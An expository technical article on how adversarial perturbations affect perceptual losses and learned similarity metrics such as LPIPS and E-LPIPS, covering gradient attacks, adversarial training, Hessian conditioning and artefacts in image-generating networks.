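# Adversarial robustness of perceptual losses in style transfer and super-resolution

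## Perceptual losses, adversarial perturbations and where they meet

A perceptual loss measures the difference between two images by comparing the activations they produce inside a pretrained neural network, instead of comparing their pixels. Researchers use perceptual losses mostly to train networks that output images. In style transfer, the output keeps the scene of a photograph and takes on the colours and brushwork of a painting. In super-resolution, the output is an enlarged copy of a small image, with added fine detail. The pretrained network was usually trained to classify photographs, and image classifiers have a well-documented weakness in that a change too slight for a viewer to notice can make them give a completely different answer. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation when someone chooses it for this effect. The adversarial robustness of perceptual losses concerns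 how much of this weakness passes from the classifier to the loss, and from the loss to the networks trained with it.

### From pixels to features

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common score in super-resolution, expresses the same error in decibels. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016) argued in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* that this error does not capture what people perceive. Two copies of a photograph offset by one pixel look the same to people, but the error is large because the pixel values differ wherever there is an edge or texture.

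*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives a starker example, a pattern of black and white stripes. Shifting the pattern by the width of one stripe turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A plain grey rectangle is only half as far from the original at every pixel, so it counts as the better copy by pixel distance. Networks trained on pixel error blur their output for the same reason. When the input doesn't determine where a hair or the edge of a leaf should go, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is a blurry average of the likely images.

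The alternative came from work on painting and texture. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over its input. If layer $l$ has $N_l$ filters and each produces a map of $M_l$ positions, the layer's activations form a matrix $F^l$, in which $F^l_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$. To see what a layer retains, Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations in that layer matched those of a photograph. Matching an early layer reproduced the photograph almost perfectly, while matching a late one preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. The distance between late-layer activations therefore stays small when details change slightly but grows when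 the content changes.

For style, they used a different statistic, the Gram matrix $G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$, from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), which they had released a few months earlier. An entry is large when filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix does not record where features occur. Shuffling the positions of a feature map at random, the same way for every filter, would leave the Gram matrix unchanged. This suits brushwork, whose characteristic look does not depend on where it appears in the image. It also means that a great many images share the same Gram matrix. Researchers still use this description of texture; *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) studies the Gram matrices that various networks generate.

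To render a photograph in the style of van Gogh, Gatys and colleagues again started from white noise. They minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance from the photograph's activations in layer conv4_2 and the squared distance from the painting's Gram matrices in five layers, conv1_1 to conv5_1. This optimisation is slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through VGG. Johnson and colleagues timed 500 steps at about 16 seconds for an image of 256 × 256 pixels.

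Their remedy was to train a second network to produce the answer in one pass. This transformation network, $f_W$ with weights $W$, turns an input image $x$ into an output $\hat{y} = f_W(x)$. The pretrained classifier, here the 16-layer VGG-16, serves only to score the output, and Johnson and colleagues call it the loss network, $\phi$. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the activations of its layer $j$, an array of $C_j$ channels on a grid of $H_j \times W_j$ positions. The feature reconstruction loss is the squared distance between two such arrays, divided by their size:

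$$\ell_{feat}^{\phi,j}(\hat{y},y)=\frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\,\|\phi_j(\hat{y})-\phi_j(y)\|_2^2$$

For style they normalise the Gram matrix in the same way. With $a$ and $b$ standing for two channels and $p$ running over all the positions of the grid, its entries are

$$G_j^{\phi}(x)_{a,b}=\frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\sum_{p}\phi_j(x)_{p,a}\,\phi_j(x)_{p,b},$$

and the style loss adds up the squared differences between the entries of two Gram matrices:

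$$\ell_{style}^{\phi,j}(\hat{y},y)=\sum_{a,b}\Big(G_j^{\phi}(\hat{y})_{a,b}-G_j^{\phi}(y)_{a,b}\Big)^2$$

For style transfer, Johnson and colleagues computed the feature loss at layer relu2_2, with the input photograph as the target, and the style loss at relu1_2, relu2_2, relu3_3 and relu4_3, with the painting as the target. Here relu2_2 means the activations after the second convolution of the second block. A small penalty kept neighbouring pixels similar. For super-resolution, they used only the feature loss at relu2_2, with the true high-resolution image as the target. They trained a separate transformation network for each painting and each enlargement factor (×4 and ×8).

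During training, the error signal passes back through the loss network $\phi$ into the transformation network, but only the transformation network's weights $W$ change. A style network took roughly four hours to train on 80,000 photographs. It then stylised a 256 × 256 image in 0.015 seconds, about a thousand times faster than the 500-step optimisation, and reached a combined loss that the optimiser needed 50 to 100 steps to match.

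To isolate the effect of the loss in super-resolution, Johnson and colleagues trained a second network on pixel error, with the same architecture, data and schedule. The network trained with a feature loss reconstructed eyelashes and other fine detail more sharply, but it scored lower on PSNR and left a faint cross-hatch pattern visible under magnification.

The recipe is still in routine use a decade later. *SPECSIA* (2026), on drawing-based 3D animation, trains its image generator on a sum of pixel error with weight 4.0, a VGG-19 feature distance with weight 6.0, and a GAN loss with weight 0.5. A GAN loss is a training signal from another network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Many papers call it an "adversarial loss", although it involves no adversarial attack. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) trains an image autoencoder with a VGG-16 distance fine-tuned on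 human judgements of similarity, which is the idea behind LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a widely used measure of this kind.

### How an adversarial perturbation works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial perturbations with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker can change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$, they raise the sum most by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. The sum then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the effect grows with $n$, and a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 input values. Random noise of the same size has far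 less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

The fast gradient sign method perturbs the input of a deep network by $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. It uses the gradient of the cost $J$ with respect to the input where a linear model would use the weights, and it requires one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of one digit classifier to 89.4 per cent with a change of a quarter of the brightness range, which left the handwritten digits readable.

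Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones. Their procedure, for pixel values from 0 to 255, runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image $X$ and fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change. A budget of 8 is common, often written 8/255.
2. Run the network on the current image, compute the cost (for a classifier, the negative log-probability of the correct class), and propagate it back to the pixels. The gradient tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the cost.
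3. Discard the size of the gradient, keep its sign, and move every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$.
4. Clip: pull back any value that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the range 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2. They set the number of rounds at the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\varepsilon$, which makes 10 rounds for a budget of 8.

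In one line:

$$X_{0}^{adv}=X,\qquad X_{N+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{X_{N}^{adv}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_{N}^{adv},y_{true})\big)\big\}$$

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the one-step attack halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a strong classifier in 2016, even at the smallest budgets. The iterated attack produced finer perturbations that misled the classifier more often. Recomputing the gradient at each step matters because the network is not linear over the distance the image moves. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its perturbed version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the function bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the linear account as a literal description of deep networks, though the attack works either way.

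The procedure does not require a classifier, because any quantity with a gradient can replace $J$, including the feature distance $\|\phi_j(x+\delta)-\phi_j(x)\|_2^2$ between an image and its perturbed copy. This distance is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$, where its gradient vanishes, so the attacker has to start from a random point inside the budget. Reversing the sign of the step gives a targeted attack, which pulls the features towards those of another chosen image.

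All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. A black-box attacker lacks them but can often succeed by computing the perturbation on a substitute model, because perturbations transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one perturbed image often misleads networks with different architectures, trained on different data.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed images in equal parts and cut the error of their digit classifier under the one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then showed that at larger budgets such networks merely overfit to the one-step attack and offer no resistance to the iterated one. They stated the goal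 as a problem in two layers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation in the permitted set $S$, which the iterated attack from a random start approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack has just produced. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 2017 network trained this way classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step white-box attack with budget 8. When the attacker had access only to an independently trained copy of the network, a 7-step attack left 64.2 per cent correct. The same architecture with ordinary training classified 95.2 per cent of clean images correctly, so training on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

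### Robust and non-robust features

Why should networks with nothing in common except their training data fall for the same perturbation? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations alter patterns that really do predict the label. Their definitions concern a task with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

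$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training minimises classification error and has no term that separates robust from non-robust features, so the network learns both.

The evidence is an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 training set. They perturbed each image within a small budget until a standard network classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph labelled "cat" might therefore still look to a person like an unchanged picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, against 95.3 per cent for training on the original data. Because the perturbations might have added faint visible features of the new class,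 Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed relabelling rule (every dog becomes a cat, for instance), so that a network relying on visible content would systematically predict the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues used what is effectively a feature reconstruction loss to build a training set free of non-robust features. They started from an unrelated image $x_0$ and adjusted it until its activations in the last layer before the classifier's decision matched those of a target $x$. When the network had undergone adversarial training, the result carried over the content of $x$, but with a standard network it tended to still look like $x_0$, despite the small feature distance from $x$. This layer is much deeper than relu2_2, and Johnson and colleagues found that matching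 early VGG layers tends to give images that people cannot tell from the target, so the mismatch is probably milder at the layers perceptual losses usually use. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, made the connection explicit, arguing that if the matched features make no sense to people, the stylised image won't either.

The account is disputed, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that use no predictive pattern and instead exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that non-robust features are generally useful, because real features should support good representations on their own, not only in the supervised classifiers they came from. The dispute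 matters when choosing a loss network. If the weakness comes from patterns that every network learns from the same photographs, replacing one standard classifier with another will not remove it, but adversarial training might. If it comes from quirks of particular weights, averaging the distances from several networks could be enough.

### Where an attack can act

Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that adversarial examples are a problem for feature distance. Researchers were using distance between convolutional features to approximate perceptual distance, but an adversarial image and its original look the same to people while the network represents them as different classes. How much harm this causes depends on where a system uses the features, and there are four places to consider.

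The simplest use of the feature distance is as a metric for scoring images, where an attack produces a wrong score but does not make any image worse. A standard test is two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), deciding which of two images is closer to a reference, and an attack succeeds if it reverses the decision with a change that no viewer notices. Sometimes this happens without an attacker. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) moved images by one pixel, the example Johnson and colleagues had used to dismiss pixel distance, and the LPIPS decision changed although no human participant's did. LPIPS still tolerates shifts much better than older measures. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted images by two pixels in a test of whether people can see a difference at all. The scores of two traditional metrics fell by about 18 points, while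 those of two versions of LPIPS fell by 7 and 3. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines the harder case of deliberate perturbations for a range of metrics.

Training is different because an optimiser searches for a low loss over many thousands of steps, and it finds images that only score well as readily as images that look right. Dosovitskiy and Brox described the mechanism in 2016. A feature extractor maps many images to the same activations, most of them nothing like a photograph, so a network trained on feature distance alone tends to produce high-frequency artefacts. They added a GAN loss to keep the output among natural-looking images, and a pixel loss to stabilise training. The cross-hatch pattern that Johnson and colleagues reported fits this description, and the loss is probably the cause, since their matching network trained on a pixel loss showed fewer artefacts.

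Some grids have a different origin. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (2025) reports checkerboard artefacts from training with reconstruction and VGG-16 losses, which a GAN loss reduced, but Nakano points out that convolution layers can create checkerboards on their own when the kernel size is not divisible by the stride. It is harder to explain the 2025 paper's broader result this way: the metrics that best predict human quality ratings were not reliably the best ones to train with. *HoOPOE* (2026) found the same problem in computing holograms. Optimising CVVDP, a metric based on human contrast sensitivity, produced images that scored well on the metric but could look visibly degraded. Different starting points led to similarly low losses, so the optimiser was not simply getting stuck. Since CVVDP is based on contrast sensitivity, this failure is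 not peculiar to classifier features.

The third target is the input of a finished transformation network. Here the attacker looks for a small $\delta$ that spoils the output,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f_W(x+\delta)-f_W(x)\|_2^2$$

and the loss network $\phi$ appears nowhere in the expression. Once training ends, nobody needs it. A feed-forward network in the manner of Johnson and colleagues, or a super-resolution network such as ESRGAN, runs without any copy of VGG inside. A perturbation that throws VGG's activations into disorder therefore need not do anything to $f_W$, whose sensitivity depends on its own weights and architecture. A fragile loss network could have trained a perfectly steady transformation network, and a loss in full agreement with human sight could still leave behind a transformation network that magnifies small changes in its input.

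There is still some reason to suspect a link. The loss network does influence the trained weights. Johnson and colleagues found that their style networks kept people and animals recognisable but not the background, and they attributed this to VGG's training on photographs of people and animals. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about transfer, a network that has learned to preserve VGG's features might also have learned some of the non-robust ones. This is a conjecture about $f_W$, and only attacks on $f_W$ can test it. The two networks from the super-resolution experiment would suit such a test because one was trained on features and the other on pixels, with everything else equal. Each would be attacked through its own input. Johnson and colleagues compared only the networks' image quality.

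The fourth place is in some systems that still use the pretrained network when they generate pictures. The original method of Gatys and colleagues runs VGG at every optimisation step for every picture, so a perturbation of the painting that shifts its Gram matrices also shifts the optimisation target. Many later style-transfer systems that accept any painting without retraining also keep a pretrained encoder, which turns the content image and the painting into features for a decoder to combine. A perturbation that changes these features directly changes the decoder's input. Attacks are also easier than usual because VGG's weights are public, so anyone can compute the gradients.

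## Attacks on LPIPS, the standard learned similarity metric

LPIPS gives each channel of a layer its own weight, fitted to human judgements of similarity, whereas the feature loss of Johnson and colleagues weights all channels of a layer equally. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS along with 484,000 judgements from two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) tests, each comparing two distorted copies of a 64 × 64 pixel patch. The distortions included blur, noise, JPEG compression, small shifts, colour changes and the typical artefacts of image-generating networks. A separate test set contained outputs from real programs for super-resolution, deblurring, frame interpolation and colourisation.

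To compare an image $x$ with a copy $x_0$, LPIPS passes both through a fixed classifier (AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet) and reads the activations at several layers. At each position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, the activations of all channels form a vector. LPIPS scales this vector to length one, which gives $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ for $x$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ for $x_0$. The distance is then

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw})\,\big\|_2^2$$

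where $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its weight in $w_l$. If all the weights are 1, this is equivalent to the cosine distance between the vectors. The weights are the only part that training changes, and for VGG there are 1,472 of them, one for each channel in five layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted them by having a small extra network predict the human choice from the two distances. They also tried training the whole classifier on the judgements. This raised the score on distortions like those in the training set but lowered it on the outputs of real programs.

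A metric's score is the share of people who chose the copy it rates as closer to the original. People often disagree, so no metric can score 100 per cent. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer one copy, a person chosen at random from the same group scores $p^2+(1-p)^2$ on average, which averaged 73.9 per cent over the whole test set. Pixel distance scored 63.2 per cent, SSIM, an older measure that compares local image statistics, scored 63.1 per cent, and unweighted AlexNet features scored 68.9 per cent.

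None of these distortions was designed to mislead the network. The fitted weights can increase or decrease a channel's influence but can't change what the channel responds to, so fitting them doesn't remove the classifier's weakness.

### Two attacks in opposite directions

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) required a perceptual metric to give a large distance when people see a large difference between two images, and a small distance when the images look alike to them. They used white-box attacks on 30 photographs to show that LPIPS fails both requirements.

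Their first attack looks for an image that differs greatly from a source photograph $a$ but has a small LPIPS distance from it. It pulls an image $x$ towards an unrelated photograph $b$:

$$\min_x\;\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

Kettunen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$, the attack's limit on LPIPS distance from $a$, to the LPIPS distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy, which they call the anchor. The attacked images were much further from $a$ in pixel distance than the anchor was, on average 16.2 times as far for LPIPS with VGG and 15.2 times for LPIPS with SqueezeNet. A large pixel distance doesn't prove that two images look different, since shifting a photograph by one pixel also produces one. But this attack moved the image toward an unrelated photograph, and the printed examples look wildly different from their sources.

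The second attack stays close to $a$ in pixel distance and makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible:

$$\max_x\;d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon$$

Kettunen and colleagues express the result as a multiple of the mean LPIPS distance between different images in the dataset. The attack reached 3.12 with VGG and 1.74 with SqueezeNet. With VGG, an image that is hard to tell from the original can therefore be about three times as far from it as a different image is on average. They assumed the changes were hard to see because the pixel distance was small, and didn't test this with viewers. The assumption is safer here than in the first attack, because such a small pixel distance makes a visible change unlikely.

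### Ill-conditioning

Both failures can occur when the feature map is ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. For example, suppose an image has only two adjustable properties, and the feature map multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.01. Changing the first property by 0.1 gives a feature distance of 1, while changing the second by 10 gives a distance of only 0.1. An attacker could therefore alter the first property to get a large distance from a tiny change, or the second to make a big change at a small distance.

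Kettunen and colleagues tested whether LPIPS is ill-conditioned by examining it close to a fixed image $x_0$. The distance $d(x_0,x_0+v)$ has its minimum at $v=0$, so the second derivatives determine its shape there:

$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

The matrix $H$ is called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and each eigenvalue measures how fast the distance grows along its eigenvector. In the example with two properties, the squared feature distance is $100v_1^2+0.0001v_2^2$, so the eigenvalues are 200 and 0.0002 and their ratio is one million.

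A colour photograph of 400 × 400 pixels has 480,000 values, so $H$ has 480,000 eigenvalues, far too many to compute. Kettunen and colleagues found the largest and smallest by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until one direction dominates. They estimated the spread of the rest by sampling, averaged over ten photographs and scaled the results so that the mean eigenvalue is 1. The largest eigenvalue of LPIPS was 4,540 and the smallest was 0.00000552. They measured the smallest on images of 64 × 64 pixels, where the ratio of largest to smallest was about 112 million. LPIPS is a squared distance, so we take the square root of this ratio to compare the sizes of changes to the image. A change along the flattest direction has to be about 10,600 times as large as one along the steepest to produce the same LPIPS distance.

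The eigenvalues were also strongly skewed, with most of them below the mean. LPIPS therefore hardly responds to changes along many directions, which the first attack requires, and responds very strongly along a few, which the second requires. These measurements are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it, because the Hessian describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image and the first attack moves well beyond it.

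Even a perfect model of human sight would stretch unevenly, with some directions steep and others flat, because people hardly notice a shift of one pixel but quickly notice a crooked eye. LPIPS is flawed because its steep and flat directions differ from those of people. The eigenvalues alone can't establish this, and the attack images are better evidence. Kettunen and colleagues also made videos of random changes along the 16 steepest directions of LPIPS and of their own repaired metric. In what they call an informal comparison, the changes for the repaired metric looked more natural and followed the structure of the image more closely.

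### E-LPIPS and random transformations

The repaired metric is E-LPIPS, where the E stands for ensemble. It applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images, computes the LPIPS distance and averages over many such transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\,d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\,\big]$$

Each transformation shrinks the image by a whole-number factor from 1 to 8 (usually 1), shifts it by up to seven pixels, and may mirror it or swap its two axes. It then shuffles the three colour channels and multiplies each by a random number between 0.2 and 1. The number of possible combinations is practically unlimited.

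Kettunen and colleagues made three further changes. E-LPIPS compares the input pixels and the activations of all convolutional layers, whereas LPIPS uses only the last layer at each resolution. It uses dropout, randomly switching off one per cent of the activations. It also replaces max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each small window, so an attacker can change the others freely as long as they stay smaller.

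| Kettunen and colleagues, average results | LPIPS, VGG | LPIPS, SqueezeNet | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack: pixel distance reached (anchor = 1) | 16.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Second attack: metric distance reached (mean between different images = 1) | 3.12 | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| 2AFC accuracy | 68.65% | 70.07% | 69.16% |

E-LPIPS agrees with human judgments about as well as LPIPS does, with a 2AFC accuracy between those of the two LPIPS versions. The attacks still had some effect. Under the second, a nearly identical image could reach 63 per cent of the mean distance between different photographs. The Hessian of E-LPIPS was much better conditioned than that of LPIPS, with a largest eigenvalue of 375 and a ratio of largest to smallest of about 25,600. A change in its flattest direction must therefore be about 160 times as large as one in its steepest to produce the same distance, compared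 with 10,600 times for LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues had to calculate the ratio for a simplified E-LPIPS with 256 fixed transformations and no dropout. They expect the full version to do better, because the results improved as they added transformations.

Kettunen and colleagues repeated the first attack while adding the changes one after another to find out which mattered. Against plain LPIPS with VGG, the attack reached 16.3 times the anchor distance in this run. Using all layers and average pooling lowered this to 14.5. Adding shifts, rotations and axis swaps lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, several image scales to 4.6, and dropout to 3.0. The small effect of the first step is a little surprising, because once the input pixels are part of the metric, every change to the image adds to the distance. The learned weight on the pixels was evidently too small to limit the attack much.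 They tested only one order, so the effect of each change may depend on those added before it.

Evaluating E-LPIPS once takes about 10 per cent longer than evaluating LPIPS. One random transformation per step is generally enough for training a network, because the randomness averages out over many steps. A precise distance requires averaging at least 300 evaluations, so each comparison takes far more computation when scoring images than when training.

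### Why averaging helps a metric

Random transformations had already failed as a defence for classifiers. An attacker can average the gradient over many random transformations to find a perturbation that works for most of them, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Kettunen and colleagues attacked E-LPIPS in the same way, by computing gradients through its random transformations, so E-LPIPS achieved its better results against an attack that took the defence into account.

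Kettunen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much an attacker has to control. Fooling a classifier requires changing its output layer, which has one score for each class. Attacking the metric requires controlling the activations of all the convolutional layers, and there are vastly more activations than class scores. They call the studies behind this explanation preliminary and claim no theoretical guarantee.

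The explanation fits the first attack well. The attacker has to change the picture while leaving almost every activation as it was, and has to manage this for every shifted, recoloured and shrunken version of the image. It fits the second attack less well, since a large distance can come from whichever activations are easiest to move. For the second attack, the algebra of averaging offers a simpler reason. All the transformations are linear in the pixel values, so the Hessian of the averaged distance is

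$$H_E=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\,T^{\top}H_{T(x_0)}\,T\,\big]$$

where $H_{T(x_0)}$ is the Hessian of the original distance at the transformed image. The largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices can't exceed the average of their largest eigenvalues, and it only gets that high if all the matrices share a steepest direction. In the same way, the smallest eigenvalue can't fall below the average of the smallest ones. If a perturbation depends on the exact position of every pixel, shifting the image by three pixels usually spoils it, so the steep directions of different transformations rarely coincide and the average is much less steep than its parts.

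Averaging protects a classifier less than it protects a distance metric. The distance between an image and itself is already at its minimum, so a tiny perturbation barely changes it. A classifier's scores are not at a minimum for a typical photograph, so they still have a nonzero gradient after averaging, and the attacker only has to follow it until one score overtakes another.

### Flat directions during training

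Kettunen and colleagues call training with a perceptual loss a potentially adversarial situation, even though there is no attacker. The example with two properties shows how an optimiser can leave errors uncorrected along flat directions. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. With a step size of 0.005, the error in the first property, whose eigenvalue is 200, disappears in a single step. The error in the second, whose eigenvalue is 0.0002, takes about 700,000 steps to halve. A much larger step size would make the first error grow. After one step, the loss is close to zero, but the second property has barely changed. If it started as random noise, the noise stays in the picture. Optimisers that adapt the step size separately for each value, such as Adam, can reduce this problem, but the gradient they use is just as weak.

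Dosovitskiy and Brox had measured something very similar in 2016, when they tried to recover photographs from their activations in FC6, a late layer of AlexNet. An earlier method, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, optimises the pixels until the activations match and adds only a simple preference for smooth images. Dosovitskiy and Brox scaled the errors so that 100 per cent is the error of picking another test photograph at random. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images had an error of 19 per cent in the features but 80 per cent in the pixels. A network trained on pixel error alone had an error of 79 per cent in the features and 46 per cent in the pixels.

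Dosovitskiy and Brox also removed the terms of their combined loss in turn to see what each contributes:

$$L=\lambda_{feat}L_{feat}+\lambda_{GAN}L_{GAN}+\lambda_{img}L_{img}$$

Without the GAN loss, the images were very noisy. Without the pixel loss $L_{img}$, they were good except for artefacts at the borders. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but showed things that weren't in the original photograph. With all three losses, the errors were 55 per cent in the pixels and 48 per cent in the features, so neither was as low as it could have been.

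The errors also depended on the loss network, and appeared in whatever its features failed to record. In a second experiment, with an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and restores it), using AlexNet features tended to corrupt fine details such as flower petals. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspect this is because AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. Using features from another network, trained to ignore changes of colour, made the colours slightly wrong.

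Kettunen and colleagues produced the effect in LPIPS itself by computing an average image. They took ten noisy versions $n_i$ of a photograph and searched for the image $x$ with the smallest sum of squared distances to them, $\sum_i d(x,n_i)^2$. Under pixel distance, $x$ is the ordinary average, in which the noise cancels out. The LPIPS result looked even less like the noisy versions than this average did, while the E-LPIPS result looked much like any one of them. Ten slightly shifted copies gave similar results. Kettunen and colleagues also searched for a sequence of images leading from one video frame to the next in small, equal steps. Under E-LPIPS, objects in these images often moved and turned as they would in a real video, more so than under LPIPS. The optimisation was difficult, and they regard these sequences only as proof that such results are possible.

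The effect was much weaker when they trained networks. They used the two metrics to train a standard network with 10 million parameters to remove noise from photographs, and to train networks for ×4 super-resolution. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results, but the difference was small on average. The clearest benefit was stability, because LPIPS sometimes led to strange local minima with some architectures and E-LPIPS never did.

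A plausible reason for the small gain is that a trained network has less freedom than an optimiser adjusting the pixels of a single picture. The optimiser can leave any pattern in the flat directions, but the network has to process thousands of photographs with the same weights, and the flat directions differ for each photograph. A denoising network also starts from an input that is already close to the right answer. The strange minima appeared with transposed convolutions, a type of layer known for producing grid patterns, which fits the idea that the architecture limits which flat directions the output can reach.

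Some loss networks cause more serious problems. In *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the image generator Stable Diffusion in one step instead of fifty. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed code rather than on pixels, and decoding it for every comparison is slow, so they built a version of LPIPS that compares the codes directly. It agreed with human judgements about as well as the original, but as a training loss it produced wavy, patchy artefacts, and an optimiser using it couldn't even recover a single known image.

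Applying random transformations to both codes, an idea from E-LPIPS, almost completely solved this problem. The FID, a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real photographs (lower is better), fell from 67.17 to 22.95 with the same number of training steps. LPIPS on decoded pixels reached 25.94. FID also relies on a classifier's features and could have weaknesses too, but the artefacts were clearly visible in the images. The new metric is thus another that predicts human judgements well but works badly as a loss.

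Metrics that score a picture without a reference can fail in the same way. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) trained video super-resolution networks on several such metrics, which predict human opinion very well. Training directly on them produced artefacts, which a special training procedure reduced. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared eleven metrics by using them to train networks for four tasks, including super-resolution, and asking people to rank the resulting images. They did this partly because researchers had used the existing sets of human judgements so heavily that new metrics might overfit to them.

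### Overturned judgements

Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS by making a single distance too large or too small. But people often use a metric to decide which of two images is better, and then a wrong distance matters only if it changes the decision. Abhijay Ghildyal and Feng Liu measured how often this happens in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. They used triplets from the test set of Zhang and colleagues, each made up of a reference image and two distorted copies, and kept the 12,227 on which all five human judges had agreed. They then perturbed the copy closer to the reference until the metric ranked it as farther away.

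If $s_{prey}$ is the distance of the copy under attack and $s_{other}$ that of the other copy, the attack increases

$$J=\left(\frac{s_{other}}{s_{other}+s_{prey}}-1\right)^2$$

which grows as the attacked copy moves away from the reference. Ghildyal and Liu used three attacks. The one-step gradient attack could change each pixel value by up to about 6 levels out of 255. The iterated attack took at most 30 steps and could change each value by about 4 levels. The third attack changed one pixel only, and searched for it by trial and error, using the metric's scores but not its parameters. The table gives the share of originally correct rankings that each attack overturned. Its last two columns give the share of all 12,227 triplets that the metric ranked correctly before and after the iterated attack, calculated from the published counts.

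| Metric | One-step | Iterated | One pixel | Correct before | Correct after iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 39% | 24% | 43% | 80% | 61% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% | 81% | 38% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 87% | 100% | 31% | 83% | 0.1% |
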